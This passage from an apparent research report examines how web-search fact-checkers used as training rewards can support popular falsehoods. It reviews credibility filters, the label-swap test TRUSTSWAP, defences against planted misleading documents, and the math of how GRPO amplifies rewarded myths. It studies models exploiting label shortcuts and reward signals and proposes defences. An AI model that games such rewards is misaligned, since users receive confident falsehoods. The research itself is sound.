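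The method can fail because it relies on agreement between sites. If two sites repeat the Einstein myth and one denies it, the method lowers the accurate site's score. Starting from known facts helps. When Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a database of established facts, to set the starting accuracies, the average squared error in their estimates fell from 0.105 to 0.054, though Freebase also supplied many of the answers for that test. They left the problem of copying between billions of pages unsolved.

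A site's average accuracy can also be a poor guide to a particular claim. A website may be right about thousands of birth dates and still repeat the false story that Einstein failed mathematics at school. These programs extract predefined properties, and that story doesn't fit easily into them.

### Comparing filters, rankings and labels

Ge and colleagues compared several ways of using source ratings. They took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 of the claims. The right answer was "yes" for 125 of these and "no" for 486.

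The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses the bias and factual reliability of media outlets. For sites without a rating, the researchers also tried having a language model search for information about the publisher and write its own assessment. They used the ratings in three ways:

- A filter deleted pages from low-rated sites, and the program then chose the most relevant passages from the rest.
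- A ranking formula added a multiple of the site's credibility score to each passage's relevance score, so that better sites were more likely to make the selection.
- A reliability label, in the form of a short description of the source, accompanied each passage that the answering model read.

The table gives results on the 611 claims for two of the three models tested. Macro-F1 averages separate scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so a program that always gives the more common answer does badly on it.

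| Use of source ratings | Llama-3.1 accuracy | Llama-3.1 macro-F1 | Mistral accuracy | Mistral macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 66.1% | 77.6% | 70.8% |
| Filter, human ratings | 71.5% | 66.3% | 77.7% | 71.0% |
| Filter, human and model ratings | 67.1% | 62.3% | 75.5% | 68.6% |
| Ranking, human ratings | 67.8% | 62.8% | 75.1% | 67.8% |
| Labels, human ratings | 73.2% | 68.0% | 79.9% | 73.1% |
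| Labels, human and model ratings | 75.0% | 69.3% | 80.0% | 73.5% |
| Always answering "no" | 79.5% | 44.3% | 79.5% | 44.3% |

Filtering pages by human ratings of their sites made almost no difference, perhaps because many pages came from unrated sites, which the filter kept. Using model-written ratings to filter those sites too made the answers worse. Ranking pages partly by credibility also made the answers worse, and Ge and colleagues explain that the most credible site may not have the most relevant passage. They also warn that strict filtering can remove counter-evidence a model needs.

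Labels worked best, but they improved on the same models without ratings by only about two to four points. Ge and colleagues report a ten-point gain in F1 for Llama-3.1, but their results table doesn't show it. Mistral's best accuracy was barely higher than the score for answering "no" every time. A majority vote across passages scored 79.9% with Llama-3.1, but its macro-F1 was 46%, so it was doing little more than answering "no".

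The team also tested four language-processing researchers on a sample of 20 claims. Their accuracy was 49.5% without source information and 50.3% with the human ratings. Many disputes are evidently harder to settle than the Pogba story, where knowing the outlet's rating may be enough.

### Changing the label but not the text

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, developed a test called TRUSTSWAP to check whether source-trust labels influence models in the right way. They gave models 1,584 claims with evidence labelled HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN for source trustworthiness. They then swapped the HIGH and LOW labels without changing the text or site names.

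For each version, the model gave a verdict and a confidence level, and decided whether it needed more evidence. Su and colleagues argue that labels should affect the model's confidence and its decision to search, while the verdict should depend only on the text. They argue this because labels can be wrong or outdated, an attacker might change them, and a model can express its doubts about a source through its confidence.

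Confidence and search requests moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but verdicts also changed. For example, two passages from the website of ICE, the US immigration agency, supported the claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. When the labels on both passages changed from HIGH to LOW, a trained model changed its verdict from "supports" to "not enough information".

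The researchers counted these changes when the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap. They also trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on 311 claims, rewarding correct verdicts, proper formatting and citing the right evidence. The reward didn't include trust labels, but every training claim with a LOW source was false, so the models could use the label as a shortcut to the right verdict.

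The proposed correction, trust-swap augmentation, uses each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped. The correct verdict is the same both times. GRPO compares answers only within each version, so the model can't raise its reward by relying on the label alone. The table shows how often swapping the labels changed the verdict on the largest set of claims.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with trust-swap augmentation |
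|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% |

The correction brought the smaller model roughly back to where it started. It also helped when the researchers removed all the labels, a change the model hadn't seen in training. They detected no benefit for the larger model. Explaining in the prompt how to use the labels didn't help either. With the smaller trained model, verdict changes rose from 8.9% to 20.0%, mostly because it declined to commit more often, which the prompt recommended when only low-trust evidence was available.

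A verifier's verdict should probably take the label into account in some cases. In the Pogba example, the pages contradict each other, and the outlets' records are a good reason to prefer one. A support-based reward usually uses only the verdict, so a label that changes only the verifier's confidence has no effect on training. If every source is unreliable, a filter would also change "supports" to "not enough information." Su and colleagues accept that this change may be desirable in some systems, and they report such changes separately.

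Complete reversals between "supports" and "refutes" are harder to defend. They made up 13% to 40% of the changes on the largest set of claims, depending on the model. With the smaller trained model, about three quarters of them occurred when the swap lowered the trust in every highly rated source and raised it in none. Lower trust should make the verdict less certain, but it doesn't justify the opposite verdict. The correction didn't reduce these reversals.

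### Credibility scores from a language model

Some systems have a language model score each piece of evidence instead of looking up a site's rating. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a weighted vote. GPT-4o labels each piece of evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant, and gives it four scores from 0 to 1, for how directly it addresses the claim, how well details such as names and dates match, how reliable the source is, and how much factual content it has. The average of these scores is the weight. The program adds up the weights on each side, and ties count against the claim.

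Next, the program keeps evidence from the winning side that meets a minimum quality and asks the model whether that evidence settles the claim. If the model classifies the claim as supported, a final check looks for evidence that merely quotes a rumour or concerns a different person, time or place.

Because source reliability makes up only a quarter of the weight, this vote might not reject the Einstein myth. Suppose the seven pages that repeat it score 0 for reliability, the two that deny it score 1, and all nine score 0.9 on the other three measures. Each page repeating the myth then gets a weight of 0.675 and each page denying it gets 0.925, so the myth wins by 4.7 to 1.9. The later checks use evidence only from the winning side, so they would leave out the two denials.

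CoVer reached 89.4% accuracy on the 611 claims that Ge and colleagues collected. Zhang and colleagues' version of Ge's method reached 80.8% with the same evidence and language model. CoVer's accuracy fell to 81.1% without the weighted vote and selection of evidence, but stayed at 89.4% without structured information such as pointers to the source. The gain probably came from checking whether the evidence addressed the claim rather than from knowing who published it, although some passages may still have named the outlet.

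Zhang and colleagues also tested CoVer on 33,686 posts from the social network X whose Community Notes, written by users, disagreed about whether the post was misleading. CoVer was more accurate than Ge's method (86.0% against 82.8%) but had lower balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on true and false posts (64.5% against 76.1%). About 81% of the posts counted as false. If the test had the same mix, these figures imply that CoVer caught about 99% of the false posts but accepted only about 30% of the true ones, while Ge's method caught about 87% and accepted about 65%. In this test, much of CoVer's protection against false support therefore seems to come from rejecting most claims.

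A score for a whole page can hide a false sentence on a good page or a true sentence on a bad one. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to split documents into short statements and score each one from 0 to 10. The model first checks whether the people and things in the statement exist, then whether the stated relationship between them is right. Its prompt includes the example claim that Einstein was the first recipient of the Nobel Prize in Physics, in 1921. Einstein and the prize are both real, but Wilhelm Röntgen received the first one in 1901, so the statement scores 0.

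The program combines this credibility score, $\eta$, with a measure $\Phi$ of how closely the statement matches the search query:

$$R = \alpha\Phi + (1-\alpha)\eta$$

The value of $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between relevance and credibility. The program then selects the statements with the highest $R$ and links them into chains of reasoning.

To test the scores, Jiang and colleagues mixed Wikipedia documents with misleading documents that a language model had written. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that an item from Wikipedia scores higher than an item from a misleading document. A perfect scorer has an AUC of 1, and a random scorer has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.86 for whole documents but only 0.67 for single statements. Part of the drop may be because the misleading documents also contain true statements, which deserve high scores. The model also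 has less context when it judges a single statement.

The researchers then took three sets of questions that require several facts to answer and planted one misleading document for each question. The table shows how often Llama3-8B gave exactly the right answer.

| Evidence and method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Planted document, no defence | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
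| Exclusion of low-scoring documents | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG with the model's scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG with ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

On HotPotQA, excluding low-scoring documents alone recovered most of the loss. Scoring each statement added less than two points there but helped more on the other two datasets. The gap between the last two rows shows how much accurate scores would improve the method.

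ReliableRAG's prompt tells the scoring model to judge each statement from its "internal knowledge", so evidence gets a high score if it matches what the model learned in training. A model that has learned the Einstein myth could approve the pages that repeat it and mark down the corrections. A model trained before Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister might also give a low score to every page that accurately reports the change. ReliableRAG may work well against newly invented falsehoods that contradict the model's training, but popular misconceptions are harder for it to filter out.

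### Fact-check archives, dates and detectors

Before searching the web, a verifier can look for the claim in an archive of published fact-checks. It uses a matching article as evidence if it finds one, and otherwise continues with an ordinary search. Schlichtkrull recommends this for AI agents because misleading claims often recur and earlier fact-checks are a highly effective way to debunk them, and suggests using Google's Fact Check Explorer.

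An archive of fact-checks is especially useful for a famous myth, because hundreds of copies of the myth can crowd the correction out of ordinary search results. But the verifier must match the claim to the fact-check carefully, since a fact-check of "Einstein failed mathematics" doesn't refute the true claim that he failed an entrance examination. An archive also won't help with most obscure errors, because nobody has fact-checked them.

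A date cut-off restricts the search to pages published before a chosen day. Setting it to late 2022, before ChatGPT's release, would exclude most machine-written articles, including every page about Google's imaginary "Perspectives" update of 2025. It would not exclude older errors such as the Einstein myth and the "Brazilian aardvark", and it would remove all evidence for later events, such as Burnham becoming prime minister. For facts that change, a verifier should instead prefer recent pages, so that an outdated page doesn't count as support. Both rules depend on correct dates, but a site can edit an old page or put a new date on it without checking the content.

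A fact checker can filter individual pages with a detector of machine-written text, a classifier that estimates the probability that a language model wrote the page. The fact checker then deletes or marks down pages that score above a threshold. Pangram, the detector used in the audit of AI search engines, missed almost a third of the articles from sites known for AI-generated material. If 20 of 100 search results were machine-written, a detector with that miss rate would leave about six of them. Lowering the threshold would catch more but also flag more pages written by people.

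Even a perfect detector would tell us only who wrote a page, not whether it was true. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, filtering with one would have removed the most accurate set of pages. This fits Schlichtkrull's point that style is a poor guide to truth.

### Who rates the sources

Every method that uses site ratings depends on someone's judgement, and raters disagree. In a study by Ge and colleagues, annotators assessed the sources of conflicting pages and rated 95.8% of the mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. Expert ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check were stricter than the annotators' judgements, but they flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable. The annotators considered 69.8% of those trustworthy.

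Ratings of news outlets also miss many of the sources that fact checkers need. An answer about coatis may depend on zoos and hobby sites, and one about a drug on hospital pages and company leaflets. Su and colleagues had to supplement Media Bias/Fact Check with their own list of about 150 domains and rules for web address endings. Such rules are easy to apply but treat all sites in a category alike.

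Schlichtkrull warns that biases in credibility judgements can systematically exclude marginalised groups. He cites research in which journalists rated claims from male sources as more credible than those from female sources. A program that learns from such judgements could repeat the bias every time it chooses evidence. It could also underrate a small local outlet because the raters had never heard of it.

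Human fact-checkers can explain to readers why they trusted one source over another, and readers can disagree. A verifier used in training reduces such disputes to one verdict before the model reaches its users, with no reader to question the choice of sources. FActScore was meant to measure support from a source that users themselves trust. If a developer instead trains a model with one list of approved sites, that choice affects all its users, including those who would have chosen different sources.

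## Why standard accuracy tests miss these errors

Developers usually measure a verifier's accuracy by having people label a set of claims and counting how often the verifier gives the same label. On such a test, accepting the Einstein myth counts as an error only if the people labelled the myth false, which depends on what they read before labelling it.

### Annotators who read the same pages

Suppose ten snippets repeat the myth that Einstein failed maths. An annotator who has to decide whether those snippets support the claim should label it "supported". The test therefore marks a verifier correct if it reads the same snippets and returns "supported", and wrong if it rejects the myth, perhaps because its language model was trained on text about Einstein's school certificate.

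*VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers against their citations, instructs annotators not to judge whether a claim is correct in general. They should answer "yes" if the cited excerpt supports the claim, "even if you suspect the source is wrong". These labels suit citation checking, but a verifier could match them perfectly and still accept every error in the sources.

Song and colleagues tested VeriScore's judging step in much the same way. Their annotators received each claim with its Google results, marked each result as supporting, contradicting or inconclusive, and then labelled the claim. Of four language models given the same claims and results, GPT-4o agreed most closely with the annotators. All three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they all labelled. That agreement shows that the task is clear, but three people who read the same misleading snippets can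 all reach the same wrong answer.

Tests based on an encyclopedia have the same weakness. *FEVER* (2018), an early collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, asked annotators whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe a claim. According to *OpenFActScore*, the annotators for *FActScore* followed the same steps as its program and checked facts against Wikipedia too. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), support from any Wikipedia page was enough for a fact to count as supported. If these tests had existed while Wikipedia called the coati a Brazilian aardvark, the annotators and the program would both have marked the name as correct.

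Annotators can miss these errors even when they can't see the verifier's verdicts. Amatya and colleagues had two team members label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where the two agreed, their labels matched VeriScore's on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. The team concluded that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, an underestimate. But the annotators judged the claims by the retrieved evidence, so a myth supported by ten pages could count among the 97%. A developer would also miss the myth when evaluating a trained model with the same family of verifier that had rewarded the myth in training.

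### One myth among twenty false claims

Even with correct labels, an average can hide a serious error. Suppose a test contains twenty false claims, one of them a popular myth. The verifier accepts the myth 90% of the time and each of the other nineteen 0.5% of the time. Its average rate of false support is

$$\frac{0.90 + 19 \times 0.005}{20} \approx 0.05$$

A verifier that accepts each false claim 5% of the time can have the same average false-acceptance rate as one that usually accepts a particular myth, but its errors are much easier to fix. If each run is independent, checking every claim three times and taking the majority verdict lowers its rate to 0.7%. The same procedure leaves the other verifier's average at about 4.9%, and that verifier then accepts the myth 97% of the time.

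True claims dilute the error further. If a fifth of the claims in a test are false, a checker that wrongly supports 5% of those false claims loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy. A fifth is a realistic share, since Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, found that 21% of the claims they could settle in a set of model answers were false.

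A fact checker's overall accuracy can hide weaker performance on the claims that directly answer the user's question. One study tested six language models as fact checkers and recorded whether each claim answered the question directly or added a supplementary detail. Given the relevant web page, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, just ahead of GPT-5.1 at 74.1%. On the claims that directly answered the question, however, Sonnet 5 scored only 67.0%, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.1. The overall scores mostly reflected supplementary claims, which outnumbered direct answers by about 2.5 to 1.

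### GopherCite's supported but untrue answers

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) showed how far support and truth can diverge. It introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that reads Google results and backs each answer with a verbatim quotation. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict which answers the raters preferred, and used it for reinforcement learning and to pick the best of several answers.

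GopherCite did well by this standard. Its best versions gave supported and plausible answers to 80% of the short factual questions taken from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, and to 67% of the questions taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The team also tried TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021 to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. An answer counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world. The version of GopherCite tested had supervised training but no reinforcement learning, and the reward model picked the best of 16 answers to each question. Raters judged the chosen answers once with their quotations and once without them. When the quotations were removed, raters could see TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers.

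| Model | Supported and plausible | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without quotations | Not applicable | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Since 59.3% of the answers were supported and plausible but only 22.4% were truthful, at least 36.9% were supported and plausible but untrue. Menick and colleagues warned in their abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

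When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan from a page about the drink. The raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, although it was false. Menick and colleagues point out that a true answer would have been hard to support, because the model has nothing to quote if no page states that Red Bull can't make wings grow. When asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite found an article debunking the 10% myth and answered correctly.

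The raters were told to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, the opposite of the instructions in *VetScore*. Their comments suggest they noticed that some of these answers weren't literally true, but they accepted them anyway. So an instruction about truth may not be enough when the raters' main job is to compare an answer with a quotation.

The false examples in the GopherCite paper come from misreading a slogan and a novel, *Fahrenheit 451*, in which firemen burn houses that contain books. A model from 2026 would probably recognise both. It would have more trouble with a page that seriously asserts a myth, so GopherCite's figures are more useful for showing that a supported claim can be false than for estimating how often this happens today.

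Later results on TruthfulQA have been mixed. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes a version of Llama 2 trained to quote from high-quality text such as Wikipedia. Although the training rewarded only quoting, the model became more truthful and gave more answers that were both truthful and informative. It also declined to answer somewhat more often. This fits the idea that the quality of quoted sources matters, but the model and training differ too much from GopherCite's for a direct comparison.

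Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 with the support-based reward that Chen's team had used, and its TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Most of that drop came from the supervised training before the reinforcement learning, which had already lowered accuracy to 23.6%. The reinforcement learning corrected 38 answers and spoiled 42, but it lasted only about a tenth as long as the original training, so this experiment can't rule out a larger effect. To find out whether a reward teaches misconceptions, researchers need to run TruthfulQA before and after the reinforcement learning, not just on the finished model.

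### Experts can be wrong too

Experts seem a natural source of better labels because they can look beyond the verifier's search results. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts' reliability in *DeepFact* by having PhD-level specialists check claims in AI-written research reports on questions from the specialists' own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden checks with known answers. The researchers made about four fifths of these checks by planting an error in a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The others were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported.

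The experts got only 60.8% of the hidden checks right. In the final test set, 120 of the 143 hidden checks contained planted errors. If the only labels were "supported" and "not supported", someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. On the same assumption, the experts made 56 mistakes. At most 23 of those could have been on true claims, so the experts must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones.

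Huang's team responded by making the labels open to revision. When a verifier disagrees with the current label, it has to submit its evidence and reasoning. An expert compares this with the reasons for the existing label and changes the label if the verifier has the better case. The team scores the verifier only after this review. Over three rounds with increasingly strong verifiers, the labels' accuracy on the hidden checks rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The number of claims that needed an expert fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round.

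This process can correct an error only if the verifier disagrees with the label. In what appears to be the first round, the expert and the verifier were both wrong on 16 of the 143 hidden-check claims (11.2%), and none of those labels improved. Stronger verifiers must have fixed at least three of them later, since only 13 labels were wrong at the end. A popular myth could last longer, because the expert and one verifier after another may all mark it as true.

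Huang and colleagues also reviewed two older datasets, SciFact, which contains scientific claims, and *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), which contains claims from model answers. They examined cases where their own verifier disagreed with the existing label, and often sided with the verifier. On SciFact, this raised the verifier's estimated accuracy by about ten points, to 94.7%. On *Factcheck-Bench* the estimate rose by eleven points, to 93.0%. But reviewing only disagreements can't lower the estimate, because the verifier is still marked correct on any claim that it and the original annotators both got wrong.

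According to Huang and colleagues' labels, 28% of the claims VeriScore accepted on the new benchmark were unsupported, compared with 3% in the audit by Amatya and colleagues. The benchmark's claims were much harder and many contained planted errors, so most of the gap may be unrelated to false web pages. Still, a developer who had seen only the 3% figure would have known very little about how VeriScore handles such claims.

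### A test that would detect false support

A better test would start with matched pairs, each made up of a false claim and its correction. One pair could be "Einstein failed mathematics at school" and "Einstein got top marks in mathematics at school". The two claims should be about equally detailed, because a verifier might reject a more specific correction simply for lack of evidence. Each pair has four possible outcomes:

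| Verdict on the myth | Verdict on the correction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Not supported | Supported | The verifier is right about both |
| Supported | Supported | The verifier doesn't distinguish them |
| Not supported | Not supported | The verifier avoids the myth but misses the truth |
| Supported | Not supported | The verifier prefers the myth |

A verifier that rejected every claim would score perfectly on a test containing only myths, but it would never get both claims in a pair right. Cases in the last row should be counted separately because a support-based reward would be higher for the myth than for the truth in those cases.

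Annotators should label the claims from primary sources without seeing the verifier's search results. For the Einstein pair, they would use the school certificate. *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024) offers a partial model. Its annotators searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, and recorded the article and sentences that settled each claim. But they stopped searching after three minutes if they had found no evidence, which is too short for a difficult claim, and a single article can be wrong. Each label also needs a date, because a claim about who is prime minister can be true in June and false in August.

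The tester should save a full record of each search, including the verifier's queries, the ranked results, the snippets and the text of any page it opens, because a debunking article published a week later could change the verdict. With this record, the tester can also check whether a false verdict came from a page that asserted the falsehood or from a misreading, and can give the same evidence to another judging model.

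This evidence has to come from the verifier's own search. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes collections built from the annotators' own evidence as the most favourable case, and doesn't treat even its fuller collections as equivalent to searching the open web. The verifier should also receive the same text it would in normal use. When Niwa and colleagues showed one open model the question and the full answer containing each claim, the share of claims it labelled "supported" rose from 54% to 93%.

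Tests should report results separately for popular myths, copied errors and machine-written errors. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) already sorts four datasets by where their claims came from and what kind of evidence they need, but sorting errors by how they spread would require tracing each one. Each group also has to be large enough to keep the margin of error small. If a verifier accepts 10 of 100 myths, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus six points. At the same acceptance rate with only 20 myths, it would be about 13 points.

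Finally, the tester should add a controlled number of copies of the false page to the saved results, such as zero, one, three and eight, as Yang and colleagues did for search agents in EchoSpec. The verifier should still receive only ten results, so that copies can crowd out a correction as they would in a real search. Adding the same number of copies of the true page would show whether the verifier simply follows repetition, and adding independent pages instead of copies would show whether it can distinguish repetition from confirmation.

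Such a test could also check whether instructing a model to discount copied evidence works. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its judging model to expose conflicting evidence and not to let "repeated or copied passages" outweigh the other side. A similar instruction hardly helped in *GraphEcho*, so this one may not work either.

Labelling 100 pairs in each of the three groups seems affordable. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators, and at that rate the total would be about $4,500, although finding primary sources would probably take longer than reading preselected pages.

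### What existing datasets lack

JSFactCheckBench, the dataset that Niwa and colleagues built, has several of these features. Its 1,913 claims come from model answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Annotators could use only pages from 1,397 approved domains, mainly government, newspaper and company sites, and they recorded the date and the passage that decided each claim.

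However, the models in the test also read pages from those approved domains, so the test excludes the pages most likely to mislead a web verifier. A developer could keep the labels and run a verifier on the open web instead, but the dataset would still lack deliberately matched pairs, controlled copies and a breakdown by type of error. It also contains web addresses and quoted passages but not the full pages, which may change or disappear.

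TruthfulQA lists correct and incorrect answers to each question, so it would be easy to turn into pairs of myths and corrections. But it has no saved search results, and it tests familiar misconceptions, which are a poor guide to obscure copied errors. Its answers have also been public since 2021, so a verifier might find them in a search.

*VeriTaS* (2026) takes its claims from professional fact-checks, so its labels don't depend on the verifier's search. Niwa and colleagues note that it also includes altered versions of claims with a different truth value, which are close to matched pairs. But every original claim was prominent enough for a fact-checker to examine, and a search may find that fact-check.

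*AVeriTeC* (2023) required annotators to write questions about each claim, answer them from the web, and base their verdict on those answers instead of the original fact-check. This makes the task more realistic for a verifier, but it also lets errors on web pages into the labels. *Factcheck-Bench* has annotators record whether they consider each source reliable, so a researcher could look for labels based on pages marked unreliable, though the people judging the pages are the same people who chose them.

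The hidden checks in *DeepFact* have the most certain labels because the researchers introduced most of the errors themselves. For the same reason, web pages probably don't repeat those errors. The checks therefore test whether a verifier reads carefully, but not whether it can reject a false claim that web pages support.

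## How rewarding false support changes what the model says

Suppose a test with matched pairs shows that a verifier supports "Einstein failed mathematics at school" in 90% of checks and "Einstein got top marks in mathematics at school" in only 60%. The verdicts vary between checks because the queries and search results vary. If a developer trains a model with this verifier, how often the model repeats the myth depends on the gap between those percentages, the number of other claims in each answer, and how far training moves the model from where it started.

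### When the verifier errs equally often on every claim

Take an answer with a single claim and a reward of 1 if the verifier supports it and 0 otherwise. Let $a$ be the probability that the verifier supports a false claim and $b$ the probability that it rejects a true one. A true claim then earns $1-b$ on average and a false one earns $a$, so the truth has an advantage of

$$(1-b) - a = 1-a-b$$

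With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.4$, a true claim receives 0.55 more reward on average than a false one. More errors shrink this difference and slow training, but true claims still receive more reward as long as $a + b < 1$.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, uses the same quantity to explain why training often works despite random errors. In one of the studies, researchers trained a Qwen model on mathematics and reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves an advantage of only 0.2. The model's score on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. This quantity doesn't explain everything, since a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

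### When the myth has more support than the truth

False support is concentrated on the claims that web pages repeat, rather than spread at random. For the Einstein pair, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.4, so $1-a-b$ is −0.3 and the model gets more reward for the myth than for the truth. A verifier can accept only 5% of false claims on average and still have a negative $1-a-b$ on this question.

GRPO turns that gap into a training signal by comparing each answer's reward with the group average. Suppose one of four answers contains the myth and three contain the truth. The myth's expected reward is 0.9 and each true answer's is 0.6, so the average is 0.675. Subtracting that average gives the myth an expected advantage of +0.225 and each true answer an expected advantage of −0.075.

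Individual groups will differ from this average. If the three true answers word the claim identically, they will probably all get the same verdict. The myth then scores higher than the truth in 36% of groups (0.9 × 0.4), lower in 6% (0.1 × 0.6) and ties in the other 58%, which produce no update. The expected advantages do not change.

GRPO can only reinforce a claim that the policy writes. If the starting model gives the myth in 25% of its answers, about 68% of groups of four will contain answers both with and without the myth. If it gives the myth in 1% of its answers, only about 4% of groups will contain the myth at all.

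### How far a KL penalty lets the myth spread

The KL penalty limits how far repeated updates can take the policy. Training with the penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ has the same value for every answer $y$, which gives

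$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

So if one answer earns $\Delta$ more average reward than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For the Einstein pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^3$, or about 20. If the starting model states the myth 25% of the time and the truth 75% of the time, training raises the odds of the myth from 1/3 to about 6.7, so the trained model states it about 87% of the time.

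The effect is smaller in a long answer. If the reward is $F/(T+1)$, where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total, the disputed claim in an answer with twenty claims changes the reward by only 0.3/21, or about 0.014. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds rise by a factor of 1.15 and the myth's share reaches about 28%, but a smaller $\beta$ removes the protection that length provides.

| $\beta$ | Myth's final share, answer with one claim | Myth's final share, one claim among twenty |
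|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 28% |
| 0.03 | over 99% | 35% |
| 0.01 | over 99% | 58% |
| 0.003 | over 99% | 97% |
| 0.001 | over 99% | over 99% |

Developers use values at the bottom of this table. Chen, Asai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for one model and 0.003 for another.

However, the table shows where training would end if it ran long enough, and developers usually stop well before that. Early on, the policy has barely moved, so the penalty is close to zero whatever the value of $\beta$. In a simplified picture, the log odds then change in proportion to the reward gap. Suppose training stops when the myth's share in one-claim answers has risen from 25% to 60%. The same amount of training would raise its share in twenty-claim answers only to about 26%, because the gap is 21 times smaller. Early stopping can therefore limit the myth's rise even when $\beta$ is tiny, but it equally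 limits what the policy learns from small gaps that favour the truth.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also undo the dilution if the answers in a group differ only in the disputed claim. Usually other claims differ too, which reduces the disputed claim's effect.

### A run that rewards support

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 factual questions written by another model, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work. For 3,000 of the questions, the Llama model wrote ten answers each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer with the largest share of supported claims. False support could therefore influence the model even before reinforcement learning with GRPO, which used each of the other 4,000 questions once.

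A correctly formatted answer received the reward

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

Here $W$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted answer received −1. The evidence came from Google through Serper, a service that supplies search results to programs, and Llama-3.3-70B extracted and judged the claims. The main version used $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$, which removed the middle term, a bonus for detail.

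The researchers also trained versions with other weights. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer over the starting model's.

| Model | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
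| Support and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and preference (main version) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The main version raised precision from 45.0% to 68.1%. Almost half of that gain came from the initial fine-tuning, which brought precision to 55.9%.

Chen and colleagues used different language models in the training verifier and the final evaluation, partly to check that the trained model hadn't just adapted to one verifier. But both verifiers relied on Google, so both could accept the same myth. The researchers acknowledge that the study has no human validation, and that training against one verifier could bias the model towards that verifier's quirks.

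A model can raise its precision by inventing fewer details or by repeating more popular falsehoods, and the score rises either way. Inventing fewer details probably explains most of this gain. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model wrote that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model left this out. But if one of the 39.8 claims in the average trained answer were a falsehood counted as supported, the true precision would be about 2.5 points lower than reported.

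### When leaving out the truth earns more

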